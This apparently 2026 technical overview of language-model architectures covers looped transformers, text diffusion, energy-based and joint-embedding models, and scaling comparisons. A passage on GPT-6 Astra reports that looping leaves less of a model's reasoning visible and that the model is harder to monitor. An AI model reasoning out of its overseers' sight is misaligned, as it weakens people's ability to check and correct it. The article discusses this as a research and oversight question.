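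The published test used GPT-2, a small model. In figures that Arike quotes, GPT-2 solved 16.5 per cent of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 42.9 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning. Coconut solved 34.1 per cent with hidden steps and 21.6 per cent without them, so hidden reasoning improved accuracy, but less than written reasoning did. On a logic test that requires searching through many connected statements, the Meta researchers found that Coconut did better than written reasoning, scoring 97 per cent against 78. Hidden steps may suit searches in which a model benefits from keeping several possibilities open. However, results from such a small model are weak evidence about current ones.

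### Training through many passes

Gradient descent has to work backwards through every pass, which takes about twice as much computation as running them forwards. It also needs the intermediate results from each pass, which must be stored or recomputed. To limit this work, Geiping and colleagues went backwards through only the last eight passes. With 32 passes, this halves the computation for the shared block, from the equivalent of 96 forward passes to 48.

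But with this shortcut, the corrections never reach the early passes directly. Arike suspects that this keeps a model from learning long hidden plans during pre-training. Schwethelm and colleagues found that the shortcut improved their models' predictions for a given amount of computation but lowered the exponent from 0.46 to 0.38. With eight passes, the looped weights were then worth 2.2 times as many ordinary weights, instead of 2.6. A different change, which carries several hidden states in parallel between passes, raised the exponent to 0.65, still below the value of 1 at which a repeated layer would be as good as a new one.

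Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers chose two passes because additional passes brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

### Does hidden reasoning replace the written kind?

If loops let a model do more computation before each token, it could write less. Wang and colleagues found that a looped model with no instruction training wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems. Most of the effect disappeared after training on worked examples. They suggest this happened because ordinary models had written the examples, so the looped model learned to spell out its steps in the same way. Training it on its own solutions might keep them short, but Wang and colleagues haven't tested this.

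A commenter on Arike's post, nostalgebraist, argues that hidden and written reasoning may instead reinforce each other. GPT-4 could solve some problems without writing out the steps that GPT-3.5 needed, but people gave it harder problems rather than asking it to write less. Geiping's model fits this view, since writing out its reasoning raised its GSM8K score more than it raised the baseline models' scores, and the benefit grew with the number of passes. Arike replies that the baseline scores look odd, because the larger OLMo models gained nothing from a chain of thought.

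Writing text also gives a model more storage, because every token adds an entry to the KV cache that the model can look up later, while a looped hidden state stays the same size. Writing should therefore work better than looping for tasks that produce a growing list of intermediate results. Current evidence suggests that looping reduces how much a model needs to write for a problem of given difficulty, but it doesn't show that the best models will write less overall.

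### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would leave less of its thinking visible. According to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report came from one anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who identified the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping. Astra was the first leading model reported to use looping.

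OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused and wrote that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny that the models use recurrence, and that OpenAI gave no further detail when asked. According to Kahn, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This is close to a confirmation that OpenAI uses looping, but it comes from a journalist's summary rather than a technical description.

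OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, doesn't mention the architecture but acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Gizmodo attributes this to greater intelligence, not to a change of architecture.

Pachocki's statement limits how much looping Astra can use, but several designs would fit it. A network with as many layers as GPT-4 could run all of them twice, or half of them three times. Raschka points out that an ordinary network with twice as many layers would also fit. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so nobody outside the company can express the limit as a number.

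Astra's behaviour doesn't show whether it is looped either. It needs fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same accuracy, as a looped model might. But Sol's smaller sibling, Luna, uses 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody attributes that difference to loops.

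## Text diffusion, energy-based models and joint-embedding prediction

A looped transformer still writes one token at a time. Text diffusion and energy-based models instead refine a draft, and joint-embedding models predict a summary rather than words or pixels. All three usually use a transformer as their network.

### How text diffusion works

In masked diffusion, the most common kind, training hides part of a text and the network fills it in. Nie, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, draw a share *t* at random between 0 and 1 for each text, hide each token with probability *t*, and minimise

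$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

The sum penalises low probabilities for the hidden tokens, and the factor 1/*t* makes up for the smaller number of hidden tokens when *t* is small. The network uses visible tokens on both sides of a hidden token, so it needs no mask to hide later tokens from earlier ones.

To generate text, the program starts with every position hidden. The network predicts all positions in one pass, and the program keeps the predictions with the highest confidence. Suppose someone asks what bees do with nectar:

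| Pass | Text after the pass |
|---|---|
| Start | \_\_\_ \_\_\_ \_\_\_ \_\_\_ \_\_\_ |
| 1 | Bees \_\_\_ \_\_\_ into honey |
| 2 | Bees turn \_\_\_ into honey |
| 3 | Bees turn nectar into honey |

Three passes produce five tokens, while an ordinary model would need five passes. The aim is speed, which increases with the number of tokens the program accepts per pass. Accepting more tokens per pass also raises the risk of contradictions, because the program picks the tokens in a pass independently. If "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles" are both good answers, it may write "San Angeles".

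*Large Language Diffusion Models* (February 2025) showed that text diffusion works at a useful size. Its model, LLaDA, has 8 billion weights and was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) started from the weights of an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B, and needed only 580 billion further tokens. In both models, only the partly filled text passes from one step to the next.

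### What DiffusionGemma adds

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, also carries hidden numerical states between passes. It has 25.2 billion weights, 3.8 billion of them active. Google DeepMind made it by further training Gemma 4, an ordinary model. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), this extra training used less than a tenth as many tokens as Gemma 4's original training.

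The model starts with a *canvas* of 256 random tokens instead of blanks. After each pass, the program ranks positions by uncertainty and accepts the most certain ones until their combined uncertainty reaches a limit. It replaces the rest with new random tokens. A later pass can still change an accepted token, which LLaDA's usual procedure doesn't allow. The program stops when average uncertainty is very low and two passes in a row give the same text, usually after about 12 passes and at most 48. It then adds the finished canvas to the KV cache and starts the next one.

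The hidden states preserve information that the visible tokens lose. If the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, the canvas can show only one of them. To keep both, the program also averages their embeddings in those proportions and feeds the result into the next pass. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can still follow the model's reasoning.

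### Speed and quality

DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time with the same weights, which lets us separate the effect of the extra training from that of parallel writing. The table gives results with written reasoning switched on, for a single user on one H100. Gemma 4's speed was measured with a helper that drafts a few tokens ahead for the main model to check. Without it, Gemma 4 writes 204 tokens a second.

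| Measure | DiffusionGemma, in parallel | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

In parallel mode, DiffusionGemma is almost five times as fast as Gemma 4 with its helper. It also generates less text, so an average answer takes roughly 3 seconds instead of 24. But it does much worse on hard mathematics, scoring 19 points lower on AIME. Most of that loss disappears when the same weights are used to generate one token at a time, so parallel generation seems to cause more of it than the extra training does. In programming, the extra training seems to cause more of the loss. Shorter reasoning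 may explain part of both losses.

DiffusionGemma is fast because it uses computing capacity that a GPU serving one user would otherwise leave idle while it fetches weights. It produces about 20 tokens per pass, and each pass takes only 3.2 times as long on the GPU as a pass for a single token. But every position goes through the network about 13 times, so the model does far more arithmetic per token. When a server handles about 32 or more users at once, Gemma 4 has the higher total throughput. That threshold may change, because the Google DeepMind team hadn't yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large batches.

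Nie and colleagues trained their diffusion model iLLaDA from scratch, rather than starting from an ordinary model. It has 8 billion weights and was trained on 12 trillion tokens. Before instruction training, it averaged 63.9 per cent on eight tests, compared with 63.3 for Qwen2.5-7B. About half of this lead comes from a new way of scoring multiple-choice answers. After instruction training, it averaged 67.1 per cent on seven tests, compared with 77.1 for Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues attribute the gap largely to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA didn't. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so roughly matching it in 2026 still leaves iLLaDA well behind current ordinary models. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) also finds that ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion weights write more fluently than its diffusion model.

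The best commercial diffusion models come closer to the performance of current products. Mercury 3, which the American company Inception released in October 2026, writes 1,068 tokens a second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it matches or beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at four to eight times their speed. These are the small, fast models in their families, so the result shows that diffusion can compete where response time matters, but not that it matches the largest models.

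### The cost of training

A diffusion model must learn to fill in tokens in many orders, which makes training harder. Researchers often quote a 2025 estimate that it needs 16 times as much computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 small models to check this figure in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. Their version of the original measurement gave 17.8 times as much.

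| Change to the measurement or model | Computation relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Old measurement | 17.8 |
| Scoring tokens in the order the model would write them | 12.8 |
| Also writing in blocks of 32 tokens, with a separate encoder for finished text | 7.8 |
| The same with blocks of 8 | 4.6 |
| The same with blocks of 4 | 3.0 |

Nearly a third of the gap came from the old scoring method, which averaged over random orders that the models never use in practice. The rest of the improvement limits speed. A model that writes blocks of four can produce at most four tokens per pass, so the designs that take the least compute to train also have the least potential for speed. DiffusionGemma's blocks of 256 are much larger than any in the study, which helps explain why Google DeepMind converted an existing model.

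Diffusion has an advantage when training data is scarce, because hiding different tokens on each pass lets a model keep learning from the same text. Nie and colleagues cite experiments in which diffusion models overtook ordinary language models when trained repeatedly on the same data. Their own model was still improving after 12 passes through its instruction data.

Writing in any order may also help with puzzles in which early choices depend on later ones. Dream solved 81 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles in Ye and colleagues' test, compared with 21 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. But DiffusionGemma solved none of a different set until the team trained it on such puzzles, and then it solved 84 per cent. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) treats it as an open question whether diffusion can make models more capable as well as faster.

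### Energy-based models

An energy-based model takes a question and a candidate answer and returns one number, the *energy*, which is low when the two fit together. It then improves the answer by gradient descent, with the weights fixed:

$$\hat{y}_{k+1} = \hat{y}_k - \alpha\, \nabla_{\hat{y}}\, E(x, \hat{y}_k)$$

Here *x* is the text so far, *ŷ* is the current prediction, *E* is the energy and α is the step size. After "The capital of France is", the prediction might start as a random set of probabilities for the next token. Each step shifts some probability towards tokens that lower the energy, until "Paris" has most of the probability. The model can take more steps for a harder prediction, and the final energy should indicate how good the answer is. But each step needs both a forward and a backward pass, so even one step takes about twice the computation of an ordinary prediction.

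The argument for this design is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues built transformers that compute the energy and compared them with a modern standard transformer in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025). Their models had a scaling rate up to 35 per cent higher, and extra computation when answering improved their language results by 29 per cent more than it improved the standard transformer's.

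A scaling rate measures how quickly a model's loss falls as data, weights or computation increase. If ten times the data cut an ordinary model's loss by 10 per cent, a rate 35 per cent higher would cut it by about 13 per cent. A model can have the better rate and still be worse at every size tested. The largest models tested had fewer than a billion weights, so the prediction that energy-based transformers will overtake ordinary ones relies on extending the curves far beyond the measured range.

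Later work supports the general approach more than the claim that energy identifies good answers. In *OpenEBFM*, Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained energy-based language models on three large collections of text. The models improved with size and data, and beat GPT-style models on most of 26 tasks. They use energy to refine a hidden state and then generate the token from it, so this isn't a strict replication.

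*Energy-guided Recursive Model* (2026) tested a design by Gladstone's group in a model with 45 million weights. Generating eight candidate predictions and choosing the one with the lowest total energy reduced perplexity by only 0.020 per cent. In *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026), which uses another design, the correlation between energy and error on arithmetic problems was 0.073, so energy accounted for about half a per cent of the variation in error. Both models are far smaller than those in commercial use, but the results count against one of the main reasons for preferring an energy function to an ordinary predictor.

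### Joint-embedding prediction

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and was Meta's chief AI scientist, advocates the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA). One encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the hidden or future part. A predictor then tries to calculate the second list from the first:

$$L = \lVert P(E_1(x)) - E_2(y) \rVert^2$$

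If a glass falls off a table, a model that predicts pixels must also predict where each splinter will land. A JEPA model can learn a summary that records only that the glass breaks. The prediction error can also serve as an energy, since it is low when *x* and *y* fit together. The main difficulty in training is *collapse*, in which both encoders return the same numbers for every input and the error is therefore zero. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a slowly updated copy of the first.

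The best-known results come from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how actions change a scene. A robot arm could use the model to compare possible movements and choose the one whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. The arm picked up and moved objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. These tasks were short, so they provide good evidence that the method can guide a robot but little evidence about long plans.

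LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, which is developing *world models*, systems that predict how the world will respond to actions. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that AMI Labs has $1.03 billion for this work, and that papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models are brittle.

### Is word prediction a dead end?

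Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. His main argument is that text only describes the world, while a child learns how objects behave by watching them. The Chinese overview *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) also reports his view that a system can't really be an agent unless it can predict the consequences of its actions. The same article describes a 2024 study of a language model trained only on directions for New York taxis. The model gave plausible routes but did badly when it had to take detours, which suggests that it had not learned a usable map. Because its training was so narrow, this is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

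LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of ruining the answer, an answer of *n* tokens succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *e* = 0.001 and Gemma 4's average of 7,207 tokens, the probability of success would be less than one in a thousand. But Gemma 4 solves 88 per cent of AIME problems, so either fatal errors are rarer than one in 50,000 tokens, or the model can recover from mistakes. In an example of recovery from the DiffusionGemma report, Gemma 4 was asked to give an answer before its reasoning. It wrote −1, found −25 when it worked through the calculation, and corrected itself.

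Results from late 2026 also contradict the broader claim that next-token models can't reason or plan. The leading models solve research problems in mathematics and complete long programming tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. Many of these models also learn from images, so LeCun's description of them as systems that know only text no longer fits well.

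His narrower claim, that predicting abstract representations is a better way to learn about the physical world, remains open. Success in mathematics and programming doesn't test it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute points out in 蒋's article that researchers don't agree on what a world model should represent, or on whether an internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. Researchers could test the claim directly by training a JEPA model and a model that predicts pixels or tokens on the same video with equal computation, then comparing them on long robot tasks.

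## What past changes of architecture were worth, and what a new one must overcome

Researchers often compare two architectures by asking how many times as much training computation the weaker one would need to match the stronger. This factor is the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new design reaches the same loss as an older one with a tenth of the computation, its gain is 10.

To measure the gain from a new architecture, researchers train models of different sizes at each of several computing budgets and draw a curve through the lowest losses. The gain is the horizontal distance between two such curves, which shows how much more computation one architecture needs to reach the same loss. On the curves fitted by Wang and colleagues, for example, text diffusion needs 10<sup>20</sup> operations to reach a loss of about 2.78, while ordinary models need 7.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so diffusion takes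 12.8 times as much computation. The researchers chose this loss because they had trained ordinary models on similar budgets. To compare the two at the ordinary models' best loss, they would have had to extend the diffusion curve to several times the computation of its largest run.

Loss usually falls towards a floor *E*, which reflects the part of a text that no model can predict. Suppose the old and new designs follow these curves, where *C* is training computation:

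$$L_{\text{old}} = E + a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = E + b\,C^{-\beta}$$

An old model trained with computation *C* then has the same loss as a new one trained with *C*/*f*(*C*), where

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, its gain grows with computation.

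### Two estimates of the transformer's gain

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the transformer's gain from published results by fitting a formula to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, 103 of them transformers. They found that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a roughly 22,000-fold reduction over nine years.

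They estimate that the transformer lowered the reducible part of the loss by 4.6 per cent. Because loss falls slowly as computation increases, achieving the same reduction without the transformer would take 7.2 times as much computation, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gains multiply, and five successive gains of 7.2 would come to about 19,000, so the transformer accounts for about a fifth of the total, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

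The published models also differed in their data, tokens and training, which makes the transformer's contribution hard to isolate. The formula gives every transformer the same percentage reduction in loss, so the gain can hardly vary with scale, and is 6.6 at 10<sup>22</sup> operations and 7.2 at 10<sup>25</sup>.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the effect of scale directly. They trained transformers alongside LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the leading recurrent design before 2017. Both used the same web text and tokens, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each design. With a floor of 1.9, the best runs followed

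$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to come within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. On these curves, the ratio nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 at 2017 computing levels.

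Extending the curves to 2023 levels of computation gives a 352-fold gain for the move from LSTMs to early transformers. On a logarithmic scale, that would be 72 per cent of all the gains Gundlach and colleagues could account for, compared with about a fifth in the earlier study. The share is higher mainly because they allowed the gain to grow with computation.

The evidence that the gap widens is stronger than the evidence for how large it is in large models. The transformers had at most 29 million weights, which implies about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations for the largest run, and the texts were only 128 tokens long. The LSTMs had a single layer, but a two-layer version did worse. The transformer also included improvements made after 2017, but a version without four of them had nearly the same exponent, 0.089. The estimated total gain for 2023 is 3,360-fold, but it would be 485-fold if the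 difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were a quarter smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were a quarter larger.

### What a small test can miss

If the LSTM and transformer curves held for very small models, they would meet at around 10<sup>13</sup> operations. A researcher who compared the two designs at that scale would have seen no reason to switch. The curves aren't reliable that far below the measured range, but Ho and colleagues cite other evidence that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scales.

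A small test can also miss a weakness, such as the trouble MiniMax's larger hybrids had with complex reasoning. Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that MiniMax developed a substitute test for it and improved the hybrid until it appeared to match full attention again. The company had not checked whether the substitute test still predicted real performance at a larger scale.

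A test at one size is therefore weak evidence of an architecture's value in a leading model. Curves over several budgets are better evidence, especially if researchers check them with a larger run.

### Which alternatives have scaling curves

Several groups have published such curves for the alternatives. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range. It studies the xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM that has a fixed-size memory and trains in parallel. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) presents the first such curves for a spiking language model trained from scratch.

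| Design | Source | Training computation (operations) | Result against a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| xLSTM | Beck and colleagues | 2.8 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 8.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Lower loss at every budget |
| Hybrid | Merrill and colleagues | About 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.3 to 1.9 times fewer tokens, projected for 1 to 70 billion weights |
| Looped, four passes | Schwethelm and colleagues | 4.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 2.2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, check at 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Loss higher by 0.05 to 0.08 |
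| Text diffusion | Wang and colleagues | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>, check at 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 3.0 to 12.8 times as much computation |
| Spiking | Saunders and colleagues | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup>, check at 10<sup>20</sup> | About 14 times as much computation at 10<sup>19</sup> |

Ho and colleagues took 10<sup>25</sup> operations as the budget of a leading model in 2024, so even the xLSTM curve ends at less than a hundredth of that. The xLSTM result also depends on the baseline, a transformer in the style of 2023's Llama 2 that processed texts of 8,192 tokens. In a model about 1,000 wide, comparing tokens in a text of that length takes roughly as much computation as all the other matrix operations combined. A wider model uses a smaller share of its computation for comparisons, so part of xLSTM's advantage should shrink with size.

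The best evidence for hybrids comes from a large training run. Olmo Hybrid, with 7 billion weights, reached the same loss as Olmo 3 with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and the same score on the knowledge test MMLU with 49 per cent fewer. These reductions correspond to gains in token efficiency of about 1.5 and 2 times. The Olmo 3 layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced all used attention over a limited window, so they did not compare the hybrid with a model that uses full attention in every layer.

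Their smaller runs gave nearly equal exponents for the hybrid and the transformer, which suggests a steady gain rather than a growing one. At 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower, but the uncertainty interval includes zero. Other studies conflict on whether hybrids learn more efficiently at all. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) found hybrids consistently ahead of full attention, while *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that their loss curves almost coincided. A gain between 1 and 2 fits most of this evidence.

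The spiking models from Saunders and colleagues are much further behind. They are based on SpikeGPT and its parent design, the recurrent network RWKV. With 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the transformer reached a loss of 2.67, ordinary RWKV 2.84 and the spiking version 3.06. To reach the same loss, the spiking model needed about 14 times as much computation as the transformer and 4 times as much as ordinary RWKV, estimated by interpolating between compute budgets.

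Saunders and colleagues report that the loss added by spikes falls steadily, from 0.34 at the smallest budget to 0.23 at the largest. But another table in their paper gives lower losses for the spiking models at the two middle budgets. With those figures, the added loss falls to 0.23 by 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations and then stays the same. The researchers also trained a spiking model with 10<sup>20</sup> operations, and its loss was within 0.03 of the prediction. They trained no ordinary model at that budget, so this run doesn't show whether the added loss is still falling.

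Predictions far beyond the measured range can depend mainly on the formula fitted to the data. On Wang and colleagues' curves, full-text diffusion would catch up with ordinary models only beyond 10<sup>35</sup> operations. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) concludes that diffusion matches ordinary models at scale and might eventually overtake them. The prediction that it might overtake them relies on a lower estimated floor for diffusion, while Wang and colleagues' curves have no floor.

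### Chips, recipes and a moving baseline

A new architecture also has to run on chips and software designed for existing ones. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to large matrix multiplications. Progress came when researchers began using graphics chips (GPUs). In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

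Today's AI chips may create the same problem for designs that don't rely mainly on matrix multiplication. Hooker cites capsule networks, a design for image recognition whose unusual operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. In 2020, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million, took two to three years to develop, and needed a use that would last more than three years. Chip makers therefore preferred to improve support for designs that already had customers.

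This argument can be applied too broadly, because a design can differ from a standard transformer and still suit the same chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that specialised hardware might lead the field to neglect text diffusion, yet DiffusionGemma is fast because it uses arithmetic capacity that GPUs leave idle when text is generated one token at a time.

Transformers also benefit from better-developed training recipes. Gundlach and colleagues first trained their LSTM with the settings recommended in 2017 for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent a model from memorising its data. Removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Judging by the slope of their LSTM curve, the same improvement would otherwise have taken roughly eight times as much computation. One outdated setting can therefore matter as much as a change of architecture. The researchers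 note that it took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that few people have done similar work for LSTMs.

Changes to the recipe can also make a new design look better than it is. Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 per cent on RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. But the released hybrid also used a newer method of adapting to long texts. With Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the new layers account for less than half of the improvement.

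The transformer baseline also keeps improving. If the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a twofold gain in efficiency is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. A new design can adopt many of the same improvements, such as better data, but not those specific to attention. Transformers can also gain some of an alternative's benefits. After returning to full attention for M2, MiniMax announced a sparse attention mechanism for M3, according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

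A convincing test takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used about 136,000 GPU-hours to train roughly 1,700 small models. Olmo Hybrid's main run took about 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or around 160,000 hours on H100 GPUs running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. Sun adds that some problems appear only at full scale. MiniMax found serious problems with numerical precision during reinforcement learning, after it had trained the model. Sun also warns that a change in the mix of training data can reverse the result of an earlier architecture test. An expected 1.5-fold gain may not be worth these risks to a developer.

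### Are spikes held back by hardware?

Hooker lists neuromorphic computing among the directions that struggle to get funding because they have no immediate commercial use. Supporters of spiking networks can therefore argue that these networks have lagged because GPUs suit them poorly, not because the design is weak. This is plausible for energy use, since a GPU saves little energy when units are silent. It is less convincing for learning, because unsuitable hardware makes an operation slower or more expensive but doesn't change the loss a network reaches after a given number of operations.

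Saunders and colleagues' 14-fold gap is in operations, but their count includes work that a spiking chip might skip. They found that the share of neurons that fire rises towards 0.36 as training continues, so even if a chip could skip all work for silent neurons, including in the backward pass, the spiking model would still need about five times as many operations as the transformer.

A firing share of 36 per cent is also a problem when the model runs, because it exceeds the highest break-even rate in the energy model by Yan, Bai and colleagues, which was 29.7 per cent for a single time step.

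Hardware could still have held back spiking networks indirectly, by discouraging the years of tuning that transformers received. One experiment that would help settle this is to train spiking models and quantised networks of the same precision at several compute budgets up to at least 10<sup>21</sup> operations, with equal effort spent on tuning. If the spiking models stayed behind by the same factor, better chips alone would not make them learn efficiently.

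The other experiment is to compare the same two kinds of model at equal accuracy, each on a chip designed for it and made with the same manufacturing process. Researchers would measure the energy the whole system uses, including memory. A large energy saving could justify more expensive training, because a popular model runs far more often than it is trained.

### What conversion can prove

Converting a trained transformer avoids much of the cost of a full trial. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) describes hybrids made from Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B. They keep full attention in a quarter of their layers and need about a quarter of the memory for texts of 128,000 tokens. With distillation, they scored 92.0 and 93.8 per cent on the mathematics test MATH-500. Versions converted to windowed attention without distillation scored only 17.4 and 51.0.

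Not every conversion works. MiniMax tried to convert a model to windowed attention by training it further, but performance fell noticeably as texts grew longer. Sun's explanation is that, early in training, attention learns to find and copy information from earlier in the text, and later training hardly changes these patterns.

A successful conversion proves that the new architecture can perform well with the right weights, and any saving in memory or energy when it runs is real. It doesn't prove that gradient descent would have found those weights from a random start. A converted model's total computation includes the training of its parent model. If the converted model scores slightly below its parent, as SpikingBrain does, the two stages together have used more computation for a slightly worse result, so the compute-equivalent gain is below 1.

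Conversion can also make a design look worse than it is. Distillation trains a model to copy its teacher, so the model may never learn methods that suit the new architecture better. Only training from scratch can show whether the design learns more efficiently, and researchers have trained hybrids this way at scale, but not spiking models.

### Why linear attention spread and spikes did not

Linear attention had fewer obstacles to overcome. Its chunked form consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so it runs well on the GPUs developers already own. Developers can replace some attention layers and keep the rest of the network and most of the training recipe. The resulting hybrid has a smaller KV cache, which saves money on long texts even if the hybrid learns no faster than a transformer. These advantages helped bring linear attention into Kimi K3 and the Qwen hybrids.

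Spikes change the signals throughout a network and bring little benefit on a GPU. To save energy, a developer also needs a suitable chip, and chip makers have little reason to build one at scale before a competitive spiking model exists. Converting existing models into spiking ones could help by supplying models for new chips, but quantising the same models would be just as easy, and the quantised versions would run on current hardware.

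## What another change of architecture would do to forecasts and compute-based rules

Most forecasts of AI progress measure how fast models have improved and extend the trend, so the rate already includes the effect of past changes of architecture. They don't predict which architecture will come next. Several AI laws use training computation as a rough measure of a model's capability, and a design that learns more from the same computation makes that measure less reliable.

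### Architecture in a trend forecast

To track progress over several years, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They assume that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as follows:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated *k* at 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

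$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

At a rate of sixfold a year, a compute-equivalent gain of *G* is worth ln *G* / ln 6 years of algorithmic progress. A tenfold gain equals about 15 months. A 77-fold gain, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the transformer at 2017 computing levels, equals about 29 months.

These figures leave out the growth in computation. With that growth included, the leading models gained 0.55 capability units a year. A tenfold gain adds 0.168 × ln 10 = 0.39 units, or about eight months of overall progress.

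| Compute-equivalent gain | Algorithmic progress at 3× a year | Algorithmic progress at 6× a year | Overall progress of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (a good hybrid) | 4 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 15 months | 8 months |
| 77 | 47 months | 29 months | 16 months |

Three other estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) imply rates of about three to four times a year, close to the threefold rate. The sixfold rate is very uncertain. It ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which Llama generation supplies *k*. At 50-fold a year, a tenfold gain would equal only seven months of progress.

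A forecaster who adds a new architecture to this trend may count the same progress twice, because the sixfold annual rate already includes improvements in architecture. Sustaining that rate would take more than four 1.5-fold gains every year. If developers adopted a tenfold gain over 15 months and made no other improvements, they would only keep the trend going. If they adopted it within a few months and other work continued as usual, the leading models would get as much as eight months ahead of the trend.

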